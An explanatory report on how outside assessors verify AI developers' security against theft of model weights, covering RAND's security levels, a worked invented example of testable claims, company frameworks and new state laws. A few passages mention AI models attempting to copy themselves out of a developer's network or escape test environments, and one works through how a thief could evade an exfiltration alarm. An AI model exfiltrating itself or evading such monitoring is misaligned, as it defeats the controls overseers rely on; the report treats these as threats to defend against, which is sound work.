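# Third-party verification of an AI developer's security measures

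## What is being verified, and against what

In third-party verification of AI security, an outside expert or firm, called the assessor, checks whether an AI developer protects its models as well as it claims. A typical claim is that a criminal group could not steal the developer's most capable model. The assessor examines evidence that the public never sees and reports a conclusion, much as a financial auditor reads a company's books and gives investors an opinion on them.

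Third-party verification of AI developers' security is a new practice. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and researchers where AI security most needs progress. Protocols for auditing AI companies and their systems ranked seventh in importance. Three of the twelve authors work for Irregular, which sells such audits, and they disclose that it could profit from the recommendation. The ranking came from the experts interviewed, though Irregular's staff helped design the interviews.

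### What a developer has to protect

The obvious target for a thief is the model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer, free of its monitoring and restrictions, and without paying for training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. By comparison, it gives an estimated cost of half a cent or less per thousand tokens for the computing power to run such a model (a token is a word or part of one). The defender's one natural advantage is the size of the weights. Those of a frontier model, meaning one at or near the state of the art, fill terabytes, so a thief has to move a great deal of data undetected.

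Training code and the know-how behind it don't have this bulk. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) points out that a valuable technique can leak through a conversation or a glance at a screen, and that it exists in source files, chat messages and researchers' memories at the same time. Such techniques are also worth stealing, because better algorithms halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

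A developer also has to keep systems under test isolated. Engineers test whether an unreleased model can break into computers by running it in a closed-off environment, which must be secured as carefully as the storage for the weights. Here the danger comes from the model inside the environment. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) would confine experiments that AI models carry out to environments separate from the machines that hold the weights. It also classifies a model that tries to copy itself out of the developer's network as a distinct form of insider threat, although the draft has no measures specific to that threat yet.

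### Controls, objectives and two separate questions

A control is a single security measure, technical or organisational. Examples include vetting staff before they get access, requiring a second employee's approval before anyone can open the weights, logging every access, and using hardware to limit how fast data can leave the machines that store the weights. At one megabyte per second, a terabyte takes about eleven and a half days to transfer, which gives someone time to notice.

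The mitigation objective is the result that the controls must achieve. It specifies what the developer is protecting and the adversary's skill, money, time and inside help. Many developers publish objectives of roughly this kind in their safety frameworks. An assessor who receives an objective and a list of controls must find out whether the controls are in place and working, and whether they are enough to meet the objective. These two questions are easy to confuse, but a developer can pass on one and fail on the other.

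Suppose a developer's objective is to prevent a criminal group from stealing its weights. It encrypts the weights on its main storage cluster, requires two approvals before anyone opens them, and logs every access. These controls work for a year without a lapse. During that year, however, a research team with proper approval copies the weights to a cheaper server for an experiment, nobody adds the copy to the inventory, and the criminal group steals the copy. The developer has failed to meet its objective even though every control worked as described. RAND lists extra, less secure copies among the ways attackers reach weights, and warns that one such copy can defeat otherwise comprehensive security.

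Suppose there is no stray copy, and the plan on paper would stop the thieves. During an outage, an engineer switches off the two-person rule so that a colleague can restore service alone, and no one switches it back on. Reading the security policy would not reveal the problem, because the policy itself is sound. RAND's list of attack routes also includes incorrect configuration.

Three terms keep these failures apart:

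- *Design effectiveness* is whether a control would do its job if it operated as described. A two-person rule fails on design if one employee can hold both of the accounts that give approval.
- *Operating effectiveness* is whether the control did operate as described over a period. The rule that the engineer switched off fails here, even if it is on again by the day the assessor visits.
- *Sufficiency* is whether all the controls together achieve the mitigation objective. The forgotten copy is a failure of sufficiency.

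An assessor can check design and operating effectiveness one control at a time. Sufficiency depends on the whole set, because strength in one area does not make up for a weakness in another. RAND points out that spending more on defences against unauthorised code does nothing to prevent a break-in at the data centre or the bribery of an employee. An assessor could therefore confirm many controls individually and still not know whether the weights are safe from the adversary named in the objective.

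### RAND's five security levels

Whether security measures are sufficient depends on which attackers they are meant to stop, and much of the field takes its terms for describing this from RAND's 2024 report. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 people, including government security specialists, security staff at frontier AI companies and experts on insider threats. They sorted attackers into five categories by capacity and listed 38 routes to a model's weights, from guessed passwords to military takeover. With the experts' help, they scored how feasible each route was for each category of attacker, from 1 to 5. They then defined a security level for each category, from SL1 to SL5, with each level including all the measures of the levels below it. They assigned measures against each route to the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 on that route, and adjusted the results after further rounds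 of consultation.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | What it typically requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs: hobbyist hackers, and experienced ones who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs, commercial security products, internal reviews |
| SL2 | Professionals who make opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | Weights only on servers, a watch on all copies across the network, mandatory outside reviews, rewards for reported flaws |
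| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees and other insiders | Few people with access, an interface that makes copying hard, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme, attack tests by an elite outside team, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies, of which the top nations can run more than 100 a year | Isolated storage for weights, hardware limits on output rate, encryption of weights even while in use, a security team that can find unknown software flaws, four independent layers |
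| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence, eight independent layers |

Insiders first appear in the table at SL3, so a developer that has done everything on the SL2 list has no basis for claiming that it can stop thieves who have help from someone on its staff. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2.

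None of the definitions a verifier checks against requires a guarantee that attacks will fail. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attacker, or most of that attacker's attempts. The SL5 wording is weaker, requiring only that a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them. RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

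Assessors have to watch for an ambiguity in the scale. RAND defines each level by a result (this attacker will likely fail) and then attaches a benchmark, a list of measures that experts think is the minimum for that result. "We are at SL3" can therefore mean that the developer has implemented the list, or that a crime syndicate would probably fail to steal its weights. Only the second is a mitigation objective. The list is evidence that the objective is met, but the strength of that evidence varies by level. The experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2, but at the top their views ranged from the SL3 list being good enough against every attacker to no system being a serious obstacle for the most capable states. A complete SL4 checklist is thus weaker support for an SL4 claim than a complete SL2 checklist is for an SL2 claim. RAND describes the benchmarks as neither a complete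 standard nor a compliance regime, and the scale does not determine which level a given model needs.

### What others have built on the levels since 2024

RAND's mid-2024 report covers only the theft, copying or imitation of weights. It does not cover training code, tampering with models, or attacks that only disable a system. Two pieces of work from 2026 address some of these gaps.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, published version 0.1 of its standard a year later. In the draft, Thiergart and colleagues describe the SL5 attacker as comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years on the operation with a budget of up to $1 billion. The standard covers research, software, and model inputs and outputs as well as the weights. Its requirements add to NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US standards institute.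 This helps assessors by turning a benchmark into numbered controls of a familiar kind. But Thiergart and colleagues concentrate on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, so that SL5 remains achievable by 2028 or 2029, and they say many other controls are necessary. They also found gaps that no developer can close alone. For example, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depended on the host computer's processor to keep their memory isolated, and commercial chip makers left physical attacks out of their threat models.

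Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, also at RAND, applied the 2024 method to algorithmic know-how. They found 44 routes of attack and defined five insight security levels, each paired with one of the same five categories of attacker. These levels supplement the ones for weights. A developer might reasonably aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its know-how if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. A claim of "SL4" in 2026 therefore has to name the asset it covers, which was not necessary in 2024.

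### Why public documents cannot answer either question

Developers need a third-party assessor partly because publishing a full account of their defences would help attackers. A thief could use a list of employees with access to the weights to choose whom to bribe, and could use an alarm's threshold to work out how slowly to copy the weights without setting it off. RAND's SL4 benchmark includes designating details about the weight security system as sensitive, so a developer trying to demonstrate SL4 would fall short of it by publishing everything. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and that most readers could not interpret them anyway. It proposes giving independent experts secure access to the confidential material, with the depth of that access helping to determine the assurance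 level of the result.

Publication would also provide limited evidence. A policy document can describe how a control should work, which is relevant to design effectiveness, but it doesn't show whether someone has switched the control off.

As a result, even well-placed people have to guess. In an undated talk, *Security*, Lisa Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few of the most advanced starting on parts of SL4. She added that this was not publicly stated anywhere. Her estimate deserves some weight because the Task Force works closely with developers' security staff, but outsiders cannot check it.

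*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic attempt to assess companies from public documents, and it shows how little those documents contain. In 2023 the White House secured voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. One of the eight commitments was to protect unreleased model weights. The paper divides the eight into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the text the companies had signed. Three concern weights: whether the company keeps them in a suitably secure environment, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it allows access only to staff whose jobs require it. Two of the researchers independently scored all 16 companies on all 30 indicators, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480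 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

Weight security averaged 22.9%, the lowest of the eight commitments; the average company score over all 30 indicators was 53.3%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points for weight security. The abstract gives the weight security average as 17% instead. The difference is due to Palantir, which has all three points in the score table but is listed in the text among the companies with none. The companies earned 11 of a possible 48 points (22.9%) if Palantir's are counted, and 8 (17%) if they are not.

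Both figures measure disclosure, not security. A zero means the search found no adequate public evidence, and the companies had never promised to publish any on this point. Wang and colleagues accept that a company may keep its commitment without disclosing how, and that complete openness about weight security could undermine that security. Some signatories largely do not build their own models, so they had less to report. Still, at least one company publicly met each of the three indicators, which suggests to Wang and colleagues that the others could disclose more without revealing much that is sensitive. A high score would not show that the weights are safe, either. OpenAI and Microsoft earned credit for stating that they have secure research environments and access rules, and the evidence for both measures is the companies' own statements.

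## Turning a stated objective into claims that can be tested

An assessor with access to a developer's internal systems still needs specific claims to test. "We protect our weights against theft" is too vague because it doesn't specify which attackers the developer means to stop. If someone steals the weights, the developer can always reply that it never meant to stop that kind of attacker. Before anyone examines a system, the two sides have to agree on what would count as failure. They do this by specifying what the objective leaves open, listing the routes an attacker could take, matching controls to those routes, and writing down what the assessor must find for each resulting claim to pass.

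### Filling in the objective

Larkfield is an invented developer with 600 employees and one frontier model, whose weights take up 1 terabyte. It keeps authorised copies in three places in a rented data centre: a storage cluster, the servers that run the model for customers, and a backup. Forty employees may open the weights, each opening needs a second employee's approval, and the log shows 600 openings in the past 180 days. Hardware limits the combined rate at which data can leave the machines that hold the weights to 1 megabyte per second.

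Larkfield's stated objective is to stop criminals and rogue employees from stealing its model. An assessor would press it on five points and might end up with this:

| What the objective must state | Larkfield's answer |
|---|---|
| Asset | A usable copy of the weights (training code and know-how fall outside the objective) |
| Adversary | A criminal group of up to ten skilled people with $1 million, or one insider with the ordinary access of their job |
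| Effort and time | Up to 180 days for each attempt |
| Tolerated chance of success | At most 5% for each attempt |
| Exclusions | Leading state intelligence services; two or more employees working together; imitating the model by questioning it through the public service |

The original wording left open whether a criminal group might be paying one of Larkfield's employees. A group with $1 million can afford a bribe, so Larkfield specifies that the group may bribe or trick one employee.

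The 5% chance of success applies to each attempt because an assessor can study how an attempt would go but cannot tell how many groups will try. The overall risk rises with the number of attempts. If ten groups each make one independent attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

Exclusions protect both sides because neither can change what the objective covers after a theft. But an exclusion based on the thief's identity is hard to apply, because the thief may never be identified and the developer would have a strong incentive to blame a foreign intelligence service. Larkfield's figures for people, money and time help because investigators who can't name the thief may still be able to judge whether the theft needed more than ten people and 180 days.

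### Routes, controls and claims

The next step is to list the ways in which the adversary could get the asset. RAND's list of 38 routes to a model's weights is an obvious place to start. Larkfield's list, cut down to six for illustration, looks like this:

| Route | Controls in the way | Claims that cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves find a copy outside the three authorised places | Inventory of copies, weekly scan of all storage | 1 |
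| An employee abuses their own access | Second employee's approval, limit and alarm on outgoing data | 2, 4 |
| Thieves take over an employee's laptop | Login keys, separate network for weights, limit and alarm on outgoing data | 3, 4 |
| Thieves break in through the public service | Separate network for weights, limit and alarm on outgoing data | 3, 4 |
| A tampered software update runs on the machines that hold weights | Limit and alarm on outgoing data | 4 |
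| Someone carries a drive out of the data centre | Encryption, with keys stored at another site | 5 |

Drawing up the table is useful even before any testing because it shows where security depends on a single measure. Only one measure protects against the tampered update, so a flaw in it would leave that route open. The stolen drive never crosses the network, so the limit on outgoing data doesn't help and encryption is the only protection.

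Larkfield and its assessor then write five claims, each with its pass condition:

1. No copy of the weights exists outside the three authorised places. It passes if the assessor's own search of all storage that Larkfield owns or rents finds no other copy, and if Larkfield's weekly scan finds all 20 dummy copies that the assessor has hidden.
2. No single employee can open the weights, suspend the approval rule or lift the limit on outgoing data. It passes if the system settings give no one person that power, whatever accounts they hold, and if all 600 openings in the log show two different people.
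3. A criminal group that controls one ordinary employee's laptop cannot reach the weights. It passes if a red team (authorised experts who attack a system to find out whether its controls hold) starts from such a laptop and fails to read any weight file. The team has five members and 30 working days.
4. No attempt can move a usable copy out over the network within 180 days. It passes if the combined limit holds at 1 megabyte per second, if an alarm sounds in every trial in which more than 1 GB of unexplained data leaves within 24 hours, and if staff cut the connection within 12 hours of every alarm, nights and weekends included.
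5. A drive taken from the data centre yields no readable weights. It passes if every drive that has ever held weights is encrypted, retired drives included, and if Larkfield stores no key in the data centre.

The second claim tests the approval rule for both design effectiveness (through the settings) and operating effectiveness (through the log).

The numbers in the fourth claim come from the objective. The weights fill 1,000 GB, but if Larkfield stores each weight in 16 bits, a thief could round it to 4 bits before copying the weights out. The copy would take up only 250 GB and would still run, with some loss of quality, so the security measures need to prevent 250 GB from leaving.

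A thief who stays just under the alarm threshold can copy 1 GB a day, or 180 GB in 180 days. After that, the thief no longer needs to avoid the alarm and can copy at full speed until someone cuts the connection. At 1 megabyte per second, a 24-hour response allows another 86.4 GB, for a total of 266.4 GB, which is enough for a usable copy. A 12-hour response allows only 43.2 GB more, for a total of 223.2 GB. A developer that chose 24 hours because it seemed fast enough would miss its objective by about 16 GB.

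Larkfield and the assessor also need a condition of sufficiency that states in advance what the assessor must show for the controls to count as enough. A simple condition would be that all five claims pass and every route within the objective has a claim. Once the results are in, the assessor has to address the harder question of whether passing five separate claims supports a single verdict.

### What a condition can prove

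Testable conditions differ in what an assessor can conclude when a developer meets them. A badly chosen condition can lead the assessor to fail a developer whose security is sound or pass one whose security is not.

A necessary condition is one without which the objective cannot hold. For Larkfield, one such condition is that no single employee can both open the weights and lift the limit on outgoing data, because an employee who could do both could steal the weights alone. Encrypting Larkfield's drives with a particular named cipher is not a necessary condition, because another cipher of equal strength would protect them just as well.

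A sufficient condition guarantees the result once it is met. Few conditions are sufficient for a whole objective, but some are enough to block a single route of attack. For example, if a drive is encrypted and the thief cannot get the key, the thief cannot read anything on it without breaking the encryption. Passing Larkfield's annual security audit is not a sufficient condition, because an audit that looked only at the listed systems would miss the forgotten copy on a cheap server.

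An indicative condition changes confidence in a claim without establishing whether it is true. The red team's failure in claim 3 is a good indicative condition because the team would have had a fair chance of getting in if the defences were weak. The failure is only indicative because the test uses a twelfth of the effort that Larkfield says it can withstand. Five people working for 30 days put in 150 person-days, while the objective allows ten people 180 days, or 1,800 person-days.

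"Nobody has stolen the weights so far" is a bad indicative condition. Copying the weights leaves the originals in place, so Larkfield would see much the same thing after an unnoticed theft. It would also see the same thing if no one had yet tried to steal them. A useful check on any proposed indicator is whether the assessor would expect a different result if the objective were unmet.

### The EU Code and Google's framework

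Published objectives rarely specify all five parts. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its security provisions, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, apply to the most advanced models. A signatory specifies the adversary by setting a Security Goal that identifies the threat actors it means to stop. The closest equivalent to a tolerated chance of success is the signatory's own criteria for acceptable risk, which it must describe and justify. For each tier of risk, it must also describe the security measures it would need, but only at a "high level".

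Signatories report to the EU's AI Office on the measures they have implemented, under rules that protect confidential information, so the regulator can learn things that the public cannot. But each report is the developer's own account of its security, and reading it does not test the controls.

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) bases its recommended security levels on what a model can do. For models that could seriously help people carry out chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber attacks, or manipulate others on a large scale, Google recommends "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers outside government. It recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially sped up AI development, and SL4 for one that could, at roughly the same cost, replace any of Google's teams working on AI capabilities.

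Google adopts RAND's goals but expressly leaves aside its lists of measures. That is better for a verifier, because the goals describe results. But RAND has no level 2+, so it doesn't state how likely a system at Google's level 2+ is to stop its intended attacker. Google gives examples of what the extra measures "may include", such as background checks and a dedicated insider-risk team, but gives no figure for how long an attacker would need or how likely they would be to succeed.

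Google is unusually frank about excluding models that greatly assist cyber attacks from higher security. It accepts that well-resourced states might want such a model, but judges that the added security would probably not justify the harm to innovation, since defenders could use automation too and society could adapt.

Finding that a model falls short of 2+ would not show that Google had broken its commitment, because the framework also treats the risk as acceptable if Google "otherwise assess[es]" that the security is adequate. Google might decide this because its measures match those on comparable models, or because it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. To show a breach, an assessor would have to challenge Google's judgment as well as its security. Google submits its infrastructure to penetration testing, in which authorised testers try to break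 in, and to "other kinds of assessments", but it does not promise to use an outside verifier.

### Meta's limit on its promise

Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* sorts models into three tiers by their risk before safeguards. For the "high" tier, Meta promises to begin protocols for tighter access to the weights and for security protections, to prevent tampering and theft. For the more dangerous "critical" tier, Meta will begin protocols for tighter access to prevent tampering or theft, but only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable".

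If thieves copied the weights of a model in the critical tier, the theft alone would not show that Meta had broken its promise, because it could have happened even if Meta had done everything practicable. An assessor would have to identify a control that Meta lacked and that would have stopped the thieves, then show that it was both technically feasible and commercially practicable. Engineers can argue about feasibility from evidence. Practicability depends on Meta's costs, schedules and plans, which are mostly unknown to outsiders, and the framework sets no cost above which a control becomes impracticable. Meta might truthfully answer that the missing control would have delayed a release by three months.

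The verb "initiate" makes the objective even harder to test, because a company that promises to "initiate protocols" for tighter access has kept its promise once it starts them, even if it loses the weights the next day.

Meta also promises to continue developing a critical model only once it has validated safeguards that reduce the risk. It recognises that active development needs a broad team, which is incompatible with strict limits on who can access the weights. The promise is a serious commitment, but it concerns the overall risk, so an assessor checking weight security still has no result to test against.

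Meta could keep the limit and make it checkable by naming a catalogue of controls and recording, before any incident, which ones it rejects as impracticable, why, and what they would cost. An assessor could then confirm that the remaining controls are in place and question the reasons for rejecting the others.

Meta writes that it will "demonstrate externally" that its safeguards are sufficient. On weight security, it promises an overview in the preparedness report it publishes for each frontier release, with redactions where needed to protect trade secrets. An assessor may use the overview to decide where to look, but publishing it doesn't verify that the weights are secure.

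### How twelve frameworks score on proof

These problems are common across the industry. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, scored the frameworks that twelve companies published after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. They drew 65 weighted criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework on each criterion from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (exemplary). Two researchers divided the criteria between them for the initial scoring, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

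The median company scored 18% overall. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that adopted the best existing provision for every criterion would score 51%, so much of what is missing already exists in some competitor's document.

Four results bear directly on verification. "Containment" is the study's word for security measures that keep a model from being stolen or from escaping.

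| Criterion | Highest score | Other scores |
|---|---|---|
| States in words how secure the model must be | G42, 90% | Google DeepMind and Meta 75%, most others below 50%, OpenAI 10% |
| Containment measures overall | Amazon, 74% | Microsoft 49%, Anthropic and OpenAI 40%, Meta 10%, xAI and Naver 0% |
| Proof that the measures meet the stated threshold | Amazon, 50% | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind 25%, the other eight 10% or less |
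| Outside verification that they meet it | Anthropic and OpenAI, 25% | No other company describes a process |

Companies are much better at stating a threshold or listing measures than at showing that the measures meet the threshold. Amazon scored 50% for proof because it uses formal methods (mathematical checks that a system behaves as specified) on some of its measures. The companies that scored 25% test their measures but don't show in advance that passing those tests would be enough.

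OpenAI is one of only two companies to describe outside verification of containment. It requires "independent security audits" for models in its "High" capability category, but has the lowest score for stating a threshold because it does not say what level of containment would be enough. An auditor could confirm that OpenAI's controls operate, but would have no published standard for deciding whether they are sufficient. Stelling and colleagues found no comparable detail about audits for the next tier up, "Critical".

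G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, undertakes in a passage quoted by the study to make it "highly unlikely" that a malicious person or organisation could obtain the weights. This objective is very ambitious because the adversaries G42 lists include state-sponsored ones, but the passage doesn't include the limits on effort or time that would make it testable. The web summary of G42's *Frontier AI Safety Framework* describes the framework's four security levels mainly through controls. Level 3 consists of encryption, access that requires several parties, and a "zero-trust" design, which checks every request, even from inside the network. The summary describes Level 4 only as "maximum security measures".

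G42 promises annual outside audits of its compliance with the framework, a promise that earned it 90% on the study's separate criterion for external audit. The value of those audits depends on how the auditor interprets compliance. Checking that G42 followed its procedures will reveal much less than assessing whether theft is highly unlikely.

Anthropic's promise at the time showed the same weakness more plainly. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to an outside review about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Under that policy, Anthropic also expected independent audits to validate its threat modelling and risk assessment, but did not require them. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with version 3, which dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, so the 25% is not a score for its current policy.

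Google and Meta have since revised their texts as well. Part of Meta's 75% came from a line in its first version that limited access to a critical model's weights "strictly" to "a small number of experts". An assessor could have counted the people with access and argued about whether the number was small. Version 2 replaced that line with "heightened access controls", which doesn't specify anything an assessor could count.

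Stelling and colleagues scored published commitments, so a company with strong security but a thin document scores badly, and one that makes promises it doesn't keep scores well. They checked whether companies described a process, without judging its quality. Their benchmark is deliberately demanding for a young industry. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third.

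Some scores are debatable too. Google DeepMind received 50% for a quantitative security threshold because it refers to RAND's levels, even though those levels don't specify a numerical chance of success. The governance scores in the study's discussion also differ from those in its tables by up to four points. Small differences between companies' scores therefore mean little, but the gap between listing measures and proving that they work is much larger than these errors.

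### The case for flexible wording

Loose commitments can reasonably be defended. Attackers change their methods, so a company that bound itself in 2024 to a fixed list of controls could be maintaining obsolete ones in 2026. Google expects the measures behind each of its levels "to evolve substantially" because AI security is still an area of active research. Stelling and colleagues write that flexible language may suit a framework meant to help a company learn how to manage new risks, and that some critics think overly rigid commitments can distort risk assessment.

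This is a good argument for flexible controls but a much weaker one for a flexible objective. Larkfield could replace its hardware limit with a better device next year and leave the fourth claim unchanged, provided that no attempt could move 250 GB out in 180 days. The EU Code leaves room for this by recognising alternative means that a developer can show to be at least as secure and more efficient.

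Sometimes the objective has to change, for instance when criminal groups acquire tools that only states used to have. The developer can then issue a dated revision that gives its reasons, and EU signatories must keep a changelog of how and why they updated their frameworks. But when Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks during the study, Stelling and colleagues found that several commitments had become vaguer without a clear justification, so outsiders could not tell whether the companies had learned something or had lowered their standards.

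Another argument against fixed thresholds, made by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is that they could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards. That may be true, but it is a reason to choose a lower objective under some conditions and is unrelated to changing threats. A company can state those conditions openly. For example, an assessor could test the commitment "SL3, or SL2 if two named competitors release similar models at SL2", even though it would be unflattering to the company.

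Loose public promises can be defended on the grounds that outside auditors see what a company actually does and can hold it to account. This is the defence most relevant to verification, and Stelling and colleagues accept it and give credit for it under some criteria. It works only if the auditor has a standard to apply, but that standard need not be public. Larkfield can publish the objective and give the five pass conditions, including the alarm threshold, only to the assessor, dated and signed before the work begins.

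## Who orders the assessment, who pays, and who may do it

The value of an outside check depends partly on who decides to have one, who chooses the assessor, and who pays. Larkfield and its assessor have agreed on what would count as a pass, but Larkfield chose the assessor, pays its fee, and could have decided against an assessment. Developers in the United States still had much the same freedom in October 2026, because the Illinois law's requirement that large developers hire an outside auditor does not apply until 2028.

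### What the laws and the Accord require

The most demanding text is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026. California followed in September with two laws, SB 813, which creates a class of state-approved assessors (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), and AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). New York's RAISE Act also regulates frontier developers. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

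| Text | What the outside check covers | Who picks the assessor | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with the law, which includes following the developer's own framework | The developer | Every year from 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | The risks of an AI system, if a developer chooses to have them assessed | The developer | The state must set its approval criteria by 1 January 2028 |
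| California AB 1405 | Controls that a company needs in order to comply with state law | The company under audit, from the state's register | From 1 January 2029 |
| New York RAISE Act | No outside audit required | No one | The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| White House Accord | Whether controls operate as intended | The company | No start date in its main clauses |

The Illinois audit applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish, implement and comply with a framework that describes their approach to ten subjects, including how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The Act sets no minimum standard for that approach, so the auditor checks weight security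 mainly against the developer's own policy.

If Larkfield promised in its framework only to log every access to the weights, an auditor who found complete logs would have to report that Larkfield had complied on that point. If Larkfield promised that a criminal group would have at most a 5% chance of stealing the weights, the auditor would have to assess whether the controls achieve that. Under the Act, then, an auditor must judge whether the controls are sufficient when the developer's framework includes a promise about how well they will work, so a cautious company lawyer has a good reason to leave such a promise out.

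The section that contains the audit duty also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and the auditor has to check compliance with the whole section. A developer could therefore also fail its audit if it publicly claimed to be safe from criminal groups while its own tests showed otherwise. The ban exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a developer that was honestly mistaken about whether its security was sufficient would probably pass.

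The auditor must also check implementation by assessing the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $3 million per violation. Legislators clarified the auditor's qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of proprietary information in response to concerns from Anthropic and others.

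Illinois took much of the rest of its law from earlier laws in California and New York, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains, but it added the annual audit itself. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither New York's RAISE Act nor SB 53, California's main law on frontier developers, requires an annual audit.

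California's SB 813 could support a broader assessment than the Illinois Act. An "independent verification organization" must show that it can assess an AI system's risks and choose suitable metrics and methods, so its assessment could cover whether security is sufficient. But the law expressly makes hiring one optional for developers. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, describes it as a voluntary and flexible framework.

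Developers gain little by volunteering for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. Under an early draft of the bill, according to the legislative summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would instead have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. That would have made developers keener to seek certification and to find a lenient certifier.

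AB 1405 regulates the auditors. From 2029, no one may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. Applicants must describe their methods, standards and certifications, but the law includes no test of their skill, and the state must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement. The auditor's report must cover whether the company implemented and followed its own safety standards, where these fall within the audit's scope, and disclose any material gaps in the evidence.

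The White House Accord commits each company to work with an external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The commitment does not include assessing whether those measures are sufficient.

The promise may not even cover the theft of model weights. The Accord describes controls that monitor what models can do in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and that prevent models from hacking into other systems, but its four layers of controls and audits do not mention model weights or thieves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord neither establishes a government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the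 agreement by arguing that several layers of review should make people more confident that the technology will work as its makers intend. The reviews might do that, but a company could comply with every clause without hiring anyone to check whether its weights are safe.

### RAND's four models

The RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways of getting developers to improve their security. It draws on a study of seven American compliance regimes, in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and on interviews with experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

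Under the strictest approach, Congress would make security standards compulsory for developers of high-risk models, and a new institute in the Commerce Department would enforce them through audits, in-person inspections and the government's own penetration tests. The case for this approach is that it covers every such developer, including unwilling ones, and is best placed to require defences against hostile states. Its drawback is the cost to the industry.

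Under federal authorisation, a developer would have to meet security standards before it could sell to the government, and an outside assessor would audit it periodically. The government would set these terms as a customer, so it would need no new law from Congress and would impose nothing on developers that don't sell to it. But a developer that does not need federal contracts could ignore the scheme, and very strict requirements might encourage more developers to do so.

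An industry consortium could instead certify its members. An outside assessor would audit each developer, a committee would review the result, and a public registry would list the certified firms. Mitch and colleagues argue that developers may take rules more seriously if they helped write them, and that engineers who run these systems know which requirements are workable. But the engineers' employers would have an interest in keeping the requirements easy.

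The remaining model is self-regulation with government help. Agencies would share intelligence, help write standards, and give developers more access to government penetration testing and staff vetting. This would impose no burden and could start with willing companies, but security would still vary between companies.

| Model | Level of security | Likelihood of compliance | Success in keeping the burden low |
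|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | Low |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | High |

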